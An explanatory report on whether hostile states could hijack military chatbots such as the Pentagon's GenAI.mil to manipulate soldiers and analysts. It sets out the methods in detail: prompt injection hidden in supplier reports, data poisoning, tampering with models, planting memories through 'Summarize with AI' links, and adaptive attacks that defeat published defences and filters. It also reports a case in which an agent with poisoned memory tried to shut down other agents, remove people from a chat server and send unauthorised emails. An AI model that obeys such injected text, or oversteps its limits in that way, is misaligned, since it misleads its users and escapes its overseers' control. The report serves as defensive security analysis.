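# Could adversaries hack military AI chatbots and use them to manipulate soldiers and intelligence staff?

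## Military chatbots and how one could be turned against its users

A military chatbot is a conversational AI system that a defence or intelligence organisation provides to its staff. Current ones run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions, summarise documents and draft papers. Defence organisations mostly buy these models from the companies that sell chatbots to the public, then run them inside government computer systems. A chatbot is compromised when an outsider or disloyal insider can steer its answers without its users knowing. The worry is that a hostile state could compromise a military chatbot and use it to change what soldiers and analysts believe, decide or feel.

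### What is in use

On 9 December 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a platform for its workforce of about 3 million service members, civilians and contractors. At first the platform offered one model, Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. All three are authorised at Impact Level 5, which *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes as the highest level for cloud systems that store sensitive but unclassified data.

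The Department of War lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as the uses of ChatGPT Mil, and officials from both OpenAI and the Pentagon say they do not want the platform's models used for combat, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. So a compromised chatbot on GenAI.mil would have access to contracts, plans and personnel files, and would affect fighting only through them.

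The platform passed one million users in two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and at the end of August the department put the total at more than 1.7 million. Figures from late September conflict. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, repeated the 1.7 million figure at a conference covered by Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. In the same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer spoke of more than 2 million users in seven days, as reported by Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Weekly users cannot exceed total users, so either Mazol's figure was out of date or the two officials were counting different things. Another of Mazol's figures, that about half a million people seem to use generative AI nearly every day, matters more for manipulation, because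 an attacker has very little to work with if someone tried the platform only once in December.

Chatbot use is patchier on classified networks. The Pentagon already runs some commercial models there. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that users of Maven, a Palantir system for military operations, have worked with both ChatGPT and Grok. (The department is removing models from Anthropic, a rival developer, after a dispute over contract terms.) In May 2026 the department signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Level 6 covers information up to secret, and Level 7 covers highly restricted data. The start date was unclear, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and in September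 Mazol still said the department was going to extend frontier models to the secret and top secret networks. An older chatbot, CamoGPT, reached classified networks first. It handles secret data and has no access to the web, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* from SOAA, an association for special operations forces.

Intelligence agencies are also adopting AI. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency planned to put AI "coworkers" in its analysts' software to help with basic tasks, and that it had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that Ellis expects these assistants to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two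 years. *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, said AI tools can speed up analysis that takes days or weeks. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, argues that no risk-free approach exists and that the agency cannot wait for one, according to *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

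Much less detail is available about other countries. Semafor reports that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI in 2024, but this does not show that its officers had a chatbot. GenAI.mil is the best example of how the parts of a military chatbot system work together.

### How an answer reaches the screen

Suppose a staff officer in a logistics command has quarterly reports from twelve companies that supply truck parts, and must recommend by Friday which contracts to renew. The officer uploads the reports and asks the chatbot for a one-page summary. One company has delivered late for three quarters in a row, and a good summary would put that near the top. This example is invented, but OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists reviewing procurement and contracting papers among the intended uses. An OpenAI official also suggested to Nextgov/FCW that logisticians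 might use the chatbot to reconcile supply and maintenance updates.

Software on the platform then joins several texts into one long input: standing instructions, perhaps some material from earlier sessions, the reports or passages from them, and the officer's question. The model computes a likely next word fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Apart from a little randomness in the choice of words, the summary therefore depends on the numbers inside the model and the text fed into it. To change the summary, an attacker has to alter the numbers or the text, or interfere with the software between the model and the screen.

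A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine how it responds to any input. A large model has billions of them, and nobody can tell by looking through them what it will do with twelve supplier reports. The developer sets the weights through training before the officer logs in. Three groups could alter the summary through the weights: the developer's own staff, anyone who breaks into the machines where the developer or the government stores them, and, much less directly, people whose writing ends up in the training data. OpenAI states that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government environment and does not train its public or commercial models. That keeps the officer's reports from leaking out through training, but outside text can still influence the summary, because a model of this kind has learned from a great deal of it before any ministry installs the model.

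The system prompt comes next. It contains the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. For the officer's chatbot, these might set the tone, forbid certain topics and require a short list of key findings. Administrators at the vendor or the department could change them, and so could an intruder with an administrator's password. Other users may also be able to write such instructions. ChatGPT Mil includes custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that a user sets up with instructions for a particular job, and Grok for Government has reusable "playbooks" meant to spread know-how around the organisation. If the officer's unit shares an assistant for contract reviews, the colleague who built it also influences what the officer reads. One added line about which suppliers count as reliable could be enough to skew the chatbot's answers,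 and the officer would have no particular reason to look for it.

Retrieval, which means fetching documents or web pages and adding them to what the model reads before it answers, gives outsiders their closest access to the model. The suppliers wrote the reports, so twelve companies have already put text in front of the model without hacking anything. GenAI.mil can also draw on Google Search. The department's launch announcement presented this connection as a way to make answers reliable, and it probably does reduce invented facts, but it also lets in text from anyone who can publish a web page and get it to rank for the right query. In June 2026 the department's chief AI office began to connect its own library of more than 50,000 defence policy documents to the platform (CDAO, 2026), and whoever can edit that library can affect answers across the department. Impact Level 5 offers little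 protection against any of this because it concerns how safely a system stores and processes data, not whether a supplier's report or any other retrieved text is misleading.

Some chatbots also have memory, which is text that the software keeps from one session and brings back in a later one. GenAI.mil offers persistent chat histories, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), and Grok for Government has persistent projects. A stored history affects a new answer only if the software feeds it back to the model, and the published descriptions do not cover this. If it does, a false statement about a supplier that enters a conversation in March could distort a summary in June, long after the document that contained it is gone. The attacker needs only to get the statement into one earlier conversation and does not need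 access to the memory itself.

Finally, tools let the model do things besides write, such as run a search, query a database or send a message. A chatbot that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps is usually called an agent. It is unclear how far GenAI.mil has gone with agents. The department says its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of them, but an official who spoke to Vincent in September complained of being unable to build agents on government systems or use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox. Access may vary between offices, or the department may count some very simple things as agents. This matters for the officer in the example, who might never open the original supplier reports if an agent collected them every quarter and emailed a finished summary. Whoever controlled the database or supplier website that the agent used could then change the summary.

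### Three kinds of attack

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. For example, a supplier that is behind on deliveries, or someone who has broken into its office computers, could hide a passage in a quarterly report instructing any chatbot to leave out delivery dates. This can work because the model receives the report and an officer's question about it as a single block of text.

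Data poisoning means planting material in training data or searchable sources to change a model's behaviour or answers. A few false trade articles praising the late supplier might be enough, even without hidden instructions, if the chatbot finds them in a web search.

Model tampering is an unauthorised change to a model's weights, its system prompt or the software around it. It generally requires much better access than the other two, but a single change could affect everyone who uses the model, including people whose documents contain nothing malicious.

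These methods overlap somewhat. A web page with hidden instructions is both a planted source and a prompt injection, and a sensible attacker would combine methods. But the methods require different levels of access, which limits who can try them. A small company can write a misleading report, while changing the weights of ChatGPT Mil would take an intelligence service or a well-placed insider.

### What counts as manipulation

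Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. A wrong summary is not enough to show it, because language models misread tables and drop important lines even without interference. If the chatbot misses the late deliveries for that reason, the officer has met an ordinary error, though the harm on Friday may be the same. Over time, an attacker's falsehoods repeatedly favor the same supplier or count against the same ally, while ordinary errors mostly follow no such pattern. Models also have consistent biases of their own, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The officer can learn almost nothing from a single bad answer about which has occurred.

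Open persuasion differs from manipulation. The late supplier is entitled to argue in its report that a port strike caused the delays, and if the chatbot's summary attributes that explanation to the supplier, the officer can accept or reject it. The chatbot manipulates the officer when it presents the excuse as its own neutral finding, or leaves out the deliveries that no strike could explain. It can also manipulate without making any false statement. If it had learned from earlier sessions that the officer was exhausted and afraid of missing a deadline, it could use that to rush the decision.

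An intruder who only copies the twelve reports gains valuable information about what the army is short of, but the officer still reads an accurate summary and makes the same recommendation. Data theft and manipulation share many techniques. Prompt injection can make a chatbot leak documents as well as distort them, and an attacker could use stolen conversations to learn what a particular officer worries about. Because of this overlap, a successful break-in is easy to misread as proof that the intruder could have changed anybody's mind, when it may show only that they got in.

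### Four conditions for an attack

To manipulate the officer through the chatbot, an attacker has to do all of the following:

1. reach the system;
2. control its answers;
3. change what users think or do;
4. stay unnoticed long enough to matter.

Since every condition has to hold, the chance that one attempt succeeds is a product. Write R, C, M and U for the four conditions in order. Then

P(success) = P(R) × P(C given R) × P(M given R and C) × P(U given R, C and M).

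If each factor is set at one half, purely for illustration, a single attempt succeeds one time in sixteen, or about 6%. This supports the view that the threat is overblown, since several steps that are each fairly likely are unlikely to all succeed. But an attacker can try more than once. Twenty independent attempts at the same odds would give a chance of 1 − (15/16)^20, roughly 73%, that at least one works. Real attempts are not independent, because a defender who catches one will start looking for the rest, so the true figure would be lower. How much lower depends largely on the fourth condition.

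An attacker can reach the system by breaking in, and intelligence agencies do suffer break-ins. *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (Backus and Miller, 2026) reports that in November 2026 intruders got into an unclassified network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public information. It was unclear who did it or how. A source said that the breach touched no classified information, and the report does not connect it with a chatbot, so it is evidence only for the first condition. Still, a network full of public information is the kind of source that an analyst's chatbot would search. The officer's case needs no break-in, because suppliers are invited to send in their reports.

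Attackers can gain different degrees of control over a chatbot. Getting one strange sentence into one summary is a limited success that falls far short of what a hostile state would want. Steering answers reliably is harder, particularly from outside, where the attacker cannot see what the officer asked or what the chatbot produced. Someone who plants a passage in a supplier report, for example, may never learn whether it worked.

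A compromised chatbot may not change what its users think or do. The officer may know the late supplier well and throw the summary away. But the pressure to rely on these systems comes from the department's leadership. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to make AI part of each day's work. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. This rule does not require anyone to believe the chatbot, but it puts a great many documents within a compromised chatbot's reach.

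How long an attacker must stay unnoticed depends on the aim. Influencing one contract decision takes only until Friday, but wearing down a headquarters' trust in an ally could take months and thousands of conversations, during which somebody might spot the pattern. The officer can check an answer by opening the twelve reports or by putting the same question to Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Comparing their answers would tend to expose tampering with one model, but it would do less against a doctored report, because all three would read it. Department staff do sometimes suspect hacking. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that on the day GenAI.mil launched, a pop-up urged staff to use AI, and at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers were behind it. A memo from Hegseth and videos on social media confirmed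 that the pop-up was genuine.

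## Three views of how serious the threat is

Nearly everyone who discusses the security of military chatbots accepts that an attacker can sometimes make a language model misbehave, but they disagree about how much this matters. Some soldiers and security researchers think hostile states are close to turning these systems against their users. The Pentagon's leadership thinks the danger is manageable and that adopting AI slowly would be worse. Others worry more about how everyday use affects users' judgement than about hackers.

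Most of these people are talking about stolen files or bad targeting as well as manipulation. Some of their arguments apply much better than others to the logistics officer with twelve supplier reports.

### The threat is near

In late 2025 Defense News interviewed current and former military officers about prompt injection. Liav Caspi, a former member of the Israel Defense Forces' cyberwarfare unit, was the bluntest, saying it was "like having a spy in your ranks." He explained that a model does not recognise a hidden instruction as an attack, so an enemy can use a model already inside the organisation to delete records or bias decisions.

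The comparison with a human spy is partly fair. Staff trust the chatbot, it reads papers that outsiders cannot, and nobody has to spend years recruiting it. But a sentence hidden in a supplier's report cannot send information back or take new orders as a spy can.

The demonstrations in the Marine Corps Times article all involve commercial products. One researcher hid commands in a Google Docs file about horses, and when ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, was asked to analyse the file, it replied "Trust No AI". Another researcher warned Microsoft of a flaw in its Copilot chatbot that might have let attackers steal emails. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". His admission is probably stronger evidence than either demonstration, because OpenAI would profit from being able to say the problem was solved. Caspi,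 by contrast, has an incentive to present the problem as serious, because he co-founded Legit Security, a company that had recently found a flaw of this kind in Copilot.

Nobody in the article described a real attack on a military chatbot. The former officials based their warning on two trends. Hackers backed by China, Russia and other states already use commercial chatbots to write malware and invent fake personas, and armed forces rely on chatbots more and more. The officials therefore expected that attackers would soon use prompt injection to make a military chatbot copy files or spread lies. This reasoning has a gap, because asking Gemini for malware takes quite different skills from hijacking somebody else's Gemini. Microsoft's annual digital defence report, which the article cites, partly fills that gap with its finding that adversaries were making more use of methods like prompt injection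 against AI systems themselves.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, shares part of this worry. He said on a podcast in March 2026 that a rogue developer could poison a model or use it to trick its military users, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*. He was explaining his objections to Anthropic during a dispute with the company, so he had a reason to make it look dangerous. But a disloyal employee at Google or OpenAI could misuse a model in the same ways.

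Heidy Khlaaf and her colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit, are just as worried but argue differently. They claim that nobody can show commercial models to be secure enough for military use, and that armed forces should not rely on what they cannot check. They do not forecast when an attack will come. Khlaaf is a safety engineer by background and worked for OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, according to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*.

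Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, begin with traceability, the practice of documenting everything that goes into a system so that a buyer can confirm that nobody interfered with it. Armed forces normally require this, but it is not possible for commercial language models, because developers train them on vast amounts of web text by unknown authors and then adjust them using ratings from large numbers of human workers. An adversary could be among the authors or the workers. Developers can add safeguards afterwards, but attackers have repeatedly bypassed them. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that "it may be impossible to guarantee the security of these systems" to a military standard, and they want governments to consider separating military models from commercial ones.

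Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran, makes much the same complaint about training data in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. He says operators do not know who wrote the source material or whether it reflects an adversary's influence. His company, EdgeRunner AI, builds AI systems for the military, so he gains if buyers distrust the big commercial models.

Separate models would help less than this suggests. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a military-only model would still make mistakes, and that outsiders who could see its answers might still extract data from it. Building one's own model deals with poisoned training data and disloyal vendors, but it does very little about prompt injection, because the model would still have to read the late supplier's report.

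Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, also call for numerical limits on how often a system may fail. Engineers of nuclear plants and weapons first set such a limit for a given use, then collect evidence that the system fails less often than that. One common scale runs from safety integrity level 1, which permits failure in 1% to 10% of the cases where the system has to act, to level 4, which permits 0.001% to 0.01%. A level 4 system fails at most once in 10,000 such cases, so it cuts the risk by a factor of at least 10,000. Khlaaf and Myers West object that nobody has agreed on thresholds like these for AI, and that developers offer general benchmarks and red teaming instead. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

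The scale doesn't fit attacks well, however, because a failure rate describes what happens across ordinary cases, while an attacker looks for the one case that fails. Even if a chatbot misread only one honest supplier report in 10,000, the officer could infer almost nothing from that rate about how it would handle a report written to deceive it. This makes Khlaaf and Myers West's standard even harder to meet than their own table suggests. It is also unclear whether paperwork needs anything near level 4. Their examples are mostly about targeting and intelligence, and a defender of GenAI.mil could reply that the platform's models draft contracts and nobody wants them for combat. That reply would be stronger if someone had said what failure rate is acceptable for contracts.

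### The threat is containable, and delay costs more

In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, a memo issued to senior leaders on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment normally means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it want, but Hegseth doesn't define the word or estimate either risk. He seems to have been thinking more about the models' own faults than about foreign hackers.

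But his orders do affect hackers' chances. The newest models must reach staff within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not in statute. GenAI.mil is to serve staff "at all classification levels". The Navy later adopted the same trade-off in its AI strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

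The best argument for adopting AI quickly is the time it could save. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports that the department told Congress in May 2026 that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. A much larger staff traditionally needs six to nine months. This was one exercise, described by the platform's owner, and it doesn't establish whether the order was any good. But even a third of that gain would be a lot to give up. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that does not sell chatbots, makes a similar case. The Pentagon's workforce is shrinking, so if the department treats AI as a subject for more research, it could end up without enough staff or the AI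 tools to make up for the shortage.

Updating models quickly might even help security. Hegseth wrote that models are becoming more robust every day and that the department should push out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. If an attacker has spent months finding wording that reliably fools one model, replacing the model may waste that effort. But a new model also has undiscovered weaknesses, and 30 days is a short time to look for them.

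One view is that the way the government runs the models contains the threat. A defence official told Nextgov/FCW that engineers built ChatGPT Mil to be separate from the commercial version. According to a former official, one defence agency builds the computing environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. OpenAI, which sells the product, says it has put safeguards in the model and the platform.

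Caspi, who coined the spy comparison, also gave the clearest argument for containment. He told Defense News that organisations cannot fully prevent prompt injection, but they can limit what a hijacked assistant can reach. The Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users restrict which Army data an AI model may use. Caspi said that an attacker still has an insider in an organisation that runs Ask Sage, "but it's sitting in one room" and cannot carry anything out. Caspi is not an Army contractor. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded Ask Sage, told Marine Corps Times that his company sees many attacks and has stopped them all. However, he is selling the product, and his company can count only the attacks it notices.

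Andre Slonopas, a member of the Virginia Army National Guard who uses Ask Sage, was also confident in the Army's defensive tools. In a September 2025 exercise, Slonopas had watched an AI attacker defeat a team of human defenders, even though the organisers had left its traffic unencrypted so that the team could see what it was doing. Slonopas concluded that defenders need AI too. The exercise concerned the networks of power utilities and other essential services, not hijacked chatbots, but it suggests that avoiding AI would not keep anyone safe.

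Caspi's locked room can stop a compromised chatbot from sending documents out, but not from misleading the officer who uses it. The doctored report, the officer's question and the slanted summary can all stay inside an Impact Level 5 cloud. Isolation helps against manipulation only where it controls what comes in, for example by letting the chatbot read only vetted documents. A logistics command that has to read its suppliers' reports cannot go that far. Containment therefore looks convincing against theft but much less so against manipulation, where it depends on staff checking the answers.

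President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), has a similar gap. It speeds up adoption but also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That requirement directly addresses model tampering and Michael's rogue developer, but it doesn't cover a supplier who hides a sentence in a quarterly report, because the supplier hasn't modified the system. The memorandum's broader call for testing could cover this case. It gave officials 120 days, until early October, to draw up baseline security practices and standard test methods.

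Some critics support military adoption of AI but object to how it is being carried out. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that the Pentagon's old barriers needed to be removed, but find that its capacity to test AI has not grown to match. The department cleared eight AI vendors for classified networks in May, up from one, without adding evaluators or facilities in proportion. They argue that rushed testing also defeats its own purpose, because troops learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it. They fault the June memorandum for not making any office responsible for assurance and not providing money for it. That criticism is slightly unfair, since the White House did tell named officials to write the strategy and the test methods, but writing test methods costs much less than running the tests.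 The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also takes a middle position. It wants armed forces to use AI but warns that language models are open to hacking and manipulation (CNAS, 2026).

### The larger danger needs no hacker

French Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on adapting its forces, worries that people who use AI a lot begin to think differently. He told the defence news outlet Defense One in an interview that they therefore have to stay able to criticise what it shows them. Studies of over-reliance on AI give this some support, including a Wharton study of "cognitive surrender", the habit of deferring to a chatbot.

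Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who co-wrote an Air Force Research Laboratory paper on the subject, sees a further problem specific to intelligence work. When everyone drafts with the same models, their writing becomes more alike, and analysts lose clues about who wrote a document and how far to trust it. Dehghani also thinks the models' orderly reasoning discourages experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions. A former senior military official told Defense One that the rush to deploy may have left no time to set up monitoring of these effects. The official expects the pressure to grow in wartime, when commanders work through their target lists in about two weeks and start demanding more targets.

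The process would be quite dull for the logistics officer. Because the first ten summaries are accurate, the officer checks the eleventh against the reports less carefully and does not open the reports at all for the thirtieth. Then the chatbot omits a row from a table, and the army renews a bad contract.

*The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, an article by Michael Aaron Cody in Foreign Policy In Focus, applies the same reasoning to secrecy. Cody, an independent writer on physics and defence policy, thinks the convenience that developers design into commercial chatbots wears down discipline. He cites research in which people disclosed more to conversational software than to other people or in questionnaires. He also notes that players of the combat game War Thunder have repeatedly posted restricted military material to win arguments about weapons. He thinks training will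 not fix this across millions of conversations and that adversaries "only have to wait for discipline to erode".

Cody is mainly concerned with leaks, but an enemy could also use leaked conversations for manipulation. Defense Daily's *An emerging risk* argues that an officer's prompts, each harmless alone, add up to a "cognitive fingerprint" of how that officer thinks. That commentary is about commercial chatbots, however, and GenAI.mil's isolation should keep most such records from an enemy unless someone breaks in.

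The users DefenseScoop interviewed in December 2025, about a week after GenAI.mil opened, still seemed to be exercising their own judgement. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the platform until someone explained what it was for. An infantry corporal used it to draft whole operating procedures but insisted on checking the output. A reservist said the chatbot "feels like a friend" but warned that its answers might be neither true nor private. This is weak evidence against Vandier and Cody, since they are talking about habits that form over years. Users can also be cautious without knowing how the tool works. A defence official told DefenseScoop that Google's tool drew on stored web content by default, and that the average user had received no training and would not know there was a setting to turn this off.

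That default setting shows how carelessness can help hackers, because it left users open to planted web pages without anyone having to attack the system. Of the four conditions for an attack, careless use makes two more likely: that users believe a false answer and that nobody notices it. In the earlier example, each condition had a one-half chance of being met, so a single attempt succeeded one time in sixteen. If carelessness raises those two chances to three quarters, the figure becomes 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/64, or about 14%, which is more than double. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

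It is much harder to say whether ordinary use is the larger danger. Careless reliance causes mistakes across millions of answers, but most of those mistakes will be trivial. An attacker gets far fewer chances but can target an important decision. Neither Vandier nor Cody compares the two harms.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. How easily can an outsider gain control? Those who think the threat is near need attacks to work reliably on government systems, and so far they have pointed mostly to consumer products. Khlaaf and her colleagues need less, only that nobody can rule such attacks out. The Pentagon's position survives some successful attacks as long as each one reaches few users and does not last. Vandier's and Cody's arguments do not depend on the answer at all.

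2. How far can a compromised chatbot move trained people? The spy comparison fails if officers treat a summary as a rough draft and go back to the reports. The case for containment fails if they do not, because isolation leaves the slanted summary on the screen. Those who fear ordinary use expect checking to decline with habit, which puts them on the same side as Caspi's warning here. None of the views requires AI-induced psychosis, the label that RAND, a research organisation, and others use for delusions or psychotic episodes linked to long chatbot use.

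3. Would a hostile state bother? A low chance of success per attempt matters little if a state makes hundreds of attempts, and a high chance matters little if it prefers bribery or ordinary hacking. The threat is near only if states want to do this. The Pentagon's case would be easier if they did not, but Hegseth justifies speed by describing a race against determined adversaries, and it would be odd to assume that the same adversaries will leave alone a platform with more than 1.7 million users. Cody thinks that they can get much of what they want by waiting.

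4. Would defences catch it? The case for containment depends on this more than any other does. It needs someone to notice when answers lean steadily towards one supplier or against one ally, which is a different job from noticing stolen files. Those who think the threat is near need such a lean to go unnoticed for as long as the attacker's aim requires. If Vandier and Cody are right, an attentive user is a defence that gets weaker each year, and a system that catches an attack in 2026 might miss the same attack in 2030.

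## Hidden instructions in the documents a chatbot reads

A supplier can get text into the logistics officer's chatbot without a password, because the officer uploads the supplier's quarterly report. Instructions hidden in the report can then influence the chatbot's answer. This technique, called prompt injection, can work because of the way language models take in text.

### Why a model follows the wrong text

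Before a model reads anything, software adds markers that label each stretch of text as the system prompt, the user's question, the model's own earlier reasoning, or outside material such as a web page. Developers then train the model to give these sources different levels of authority. If the system prompt and the user conflict, the model should follow the system prompt. It can use information from outside material but should never follow instructions in it. However, the markers are in the same stream as the rest of the text, and nothing forces the model to follow them.

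Databases once had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending their own commands separately from the text users type, so that the database cannot run that text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have such a fix, because they have no separate channel for instructions.

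*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how models tell speakers apart. The researchers wrapped ordinary web passages in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. The classifier put the chance that this text was reasoning at 85% on average when it was labelled correctly, 83% when the conversation had no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words. The labels barely affected how the model classified the text, because it was relying on how the text sounded.

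This confusion also predicts which attacks work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, those that confused the model least succeeded 2% of the time, and those that confused it most succeeded 70% of the time. Another attack imitated the model's own reasoning. When Ye and colleagues reworded the imitation to keep the argument but remove the typical style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models barely evaluated the arguments.

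### From a supplier's report to a slanted summary

Suppose the late supplier has added a passage to its report that a person reading the page would miss. When the officer uploads all twelve reports, software discards the layout and keeps the words, so the passage looks like any other sentence. The platform combines the report's text with the system prompt, the other eleven reports and the officer's request for a one-page summary. If the passage reads enough like something the officer or the department would write, the model may treat it as part of the request. It then leaves out the delivery dates, or describes the delays as settled, and summarises the other suppliers properly.

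Nothing on the screen shows that this happened. The officer got the page he or she asked for, with eleven accurate entries and a twelfth that reads just like them. The supplier's modest aim helps hide the attack, because a chatbot that suddenly changed the subject would give it away at once.

David C gives a civilian example, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. The recruiter can still spot the problem when meeting the applicant, whereas the officer might not discover it until the parts fail to arrive.

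An injection of this kind lasts for only one conversation. The officer's next conversation does not include the supplier's report, so the model's answers go back to normal. To influence a second decision, the supplier has to get a hidden instruction into the model's input again.

### Instructions that stay in memory

A hidden passage can affect later conversations if the chatbot has memory. If the passage gets the chatbot to save a note, software may add that note to those conversations, where the model treats it as one of the user's own preferences. A note that the late supplier is a trusted source could then bias the answer when the officer asks, weeks later, which companies should bid for brake pads.

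Microsoft (2026) found companies trying this on commercial assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened an assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in AI-related links in email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies in fields that included finance, health and law, and one of the companies sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools, whose makers advertise them as a way to get AI assistants to cite a website more often.

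The companies in Microsoft's report were using injection to influence what people choose. They are much closer to the late supplier than hackers are, since they want business and are trying to get it through an adviser that the customer trusts. Hackers seem to have been more interested in theft and access. *Prompt Injections* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, reports that attackers are already testing injections to steal sensitive information and get into systems.

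But Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many people clicked the links or whether anyone bought anything as a result. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions after one careless click is hypothetical. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The links open public assistants, so they would not affect GenAI.mil in their current form. An uploaded report might affect it, because Microsoft lists documents as another way to plant a memory, but only if GenAI.mil has a memory that works like this.

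Defenders may also be able to find a saved note. Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot can view its stored memories and delete any they don't recognise. This helps less when a memory links to a document that outsiders can edit. *Caging the Agents* (2026) recounts a case, documented by Shapira and colleagues, in which an outsider persuaded an AI agent to help write a "constitution" in an online document and link to it from its memory. Someone later added instructions disguised as holidays to the document, but anyone checking the memory file would have seen the same link as before. The agent then tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails.

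### Defences against an attacker who adapts

People who invent a defence usually test it on a fixed list of known attacks, and most defences do well. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. In a typical test, a program generated an injection, received the defended system's response, and used it to write a better injection. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to write successful attacks.

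Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time, although their inventors had mostly reported failure rates near zero. Two of them change the prompt. One marks the outside text as data, and the other repeats the user's request after it. They let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. Meta-SecAlign, a method of training models to resist injection, let through 2% of the standard attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. On a selection of scenarios, the automatic attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants as a group succeeded every time.

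These attackers had a lot of computing power and could see how the defended system responded. A truck-parts company would probably have neither advantage, and even an intelligence service couldn't see what the officer's chatbot wrote. But the service could practise on public models, and there is some evidence that attacks developed on one model can work on another.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant running on the same model. The emails were meant to make the assistant send a reply that its user had not authorised. The attacking model could read the assistant's system prompt and revise its emails after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for unrefined emails. The best emails, sent unchanged to assistants running on other models, worked 63.3% of the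 time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The government's versions of such models may behave differently from the public ones, but emails refined on public models would give an attacker a starting point.

### Filters and repeated attempts

A filter is a separate model, usually a small one, that scans text for injections before or after the chatbot handles it. Nasr and colleagues beat three of the four filters they tested, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. They could see each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker often could not. But many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously hostile and read like routine office policy. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate documents.

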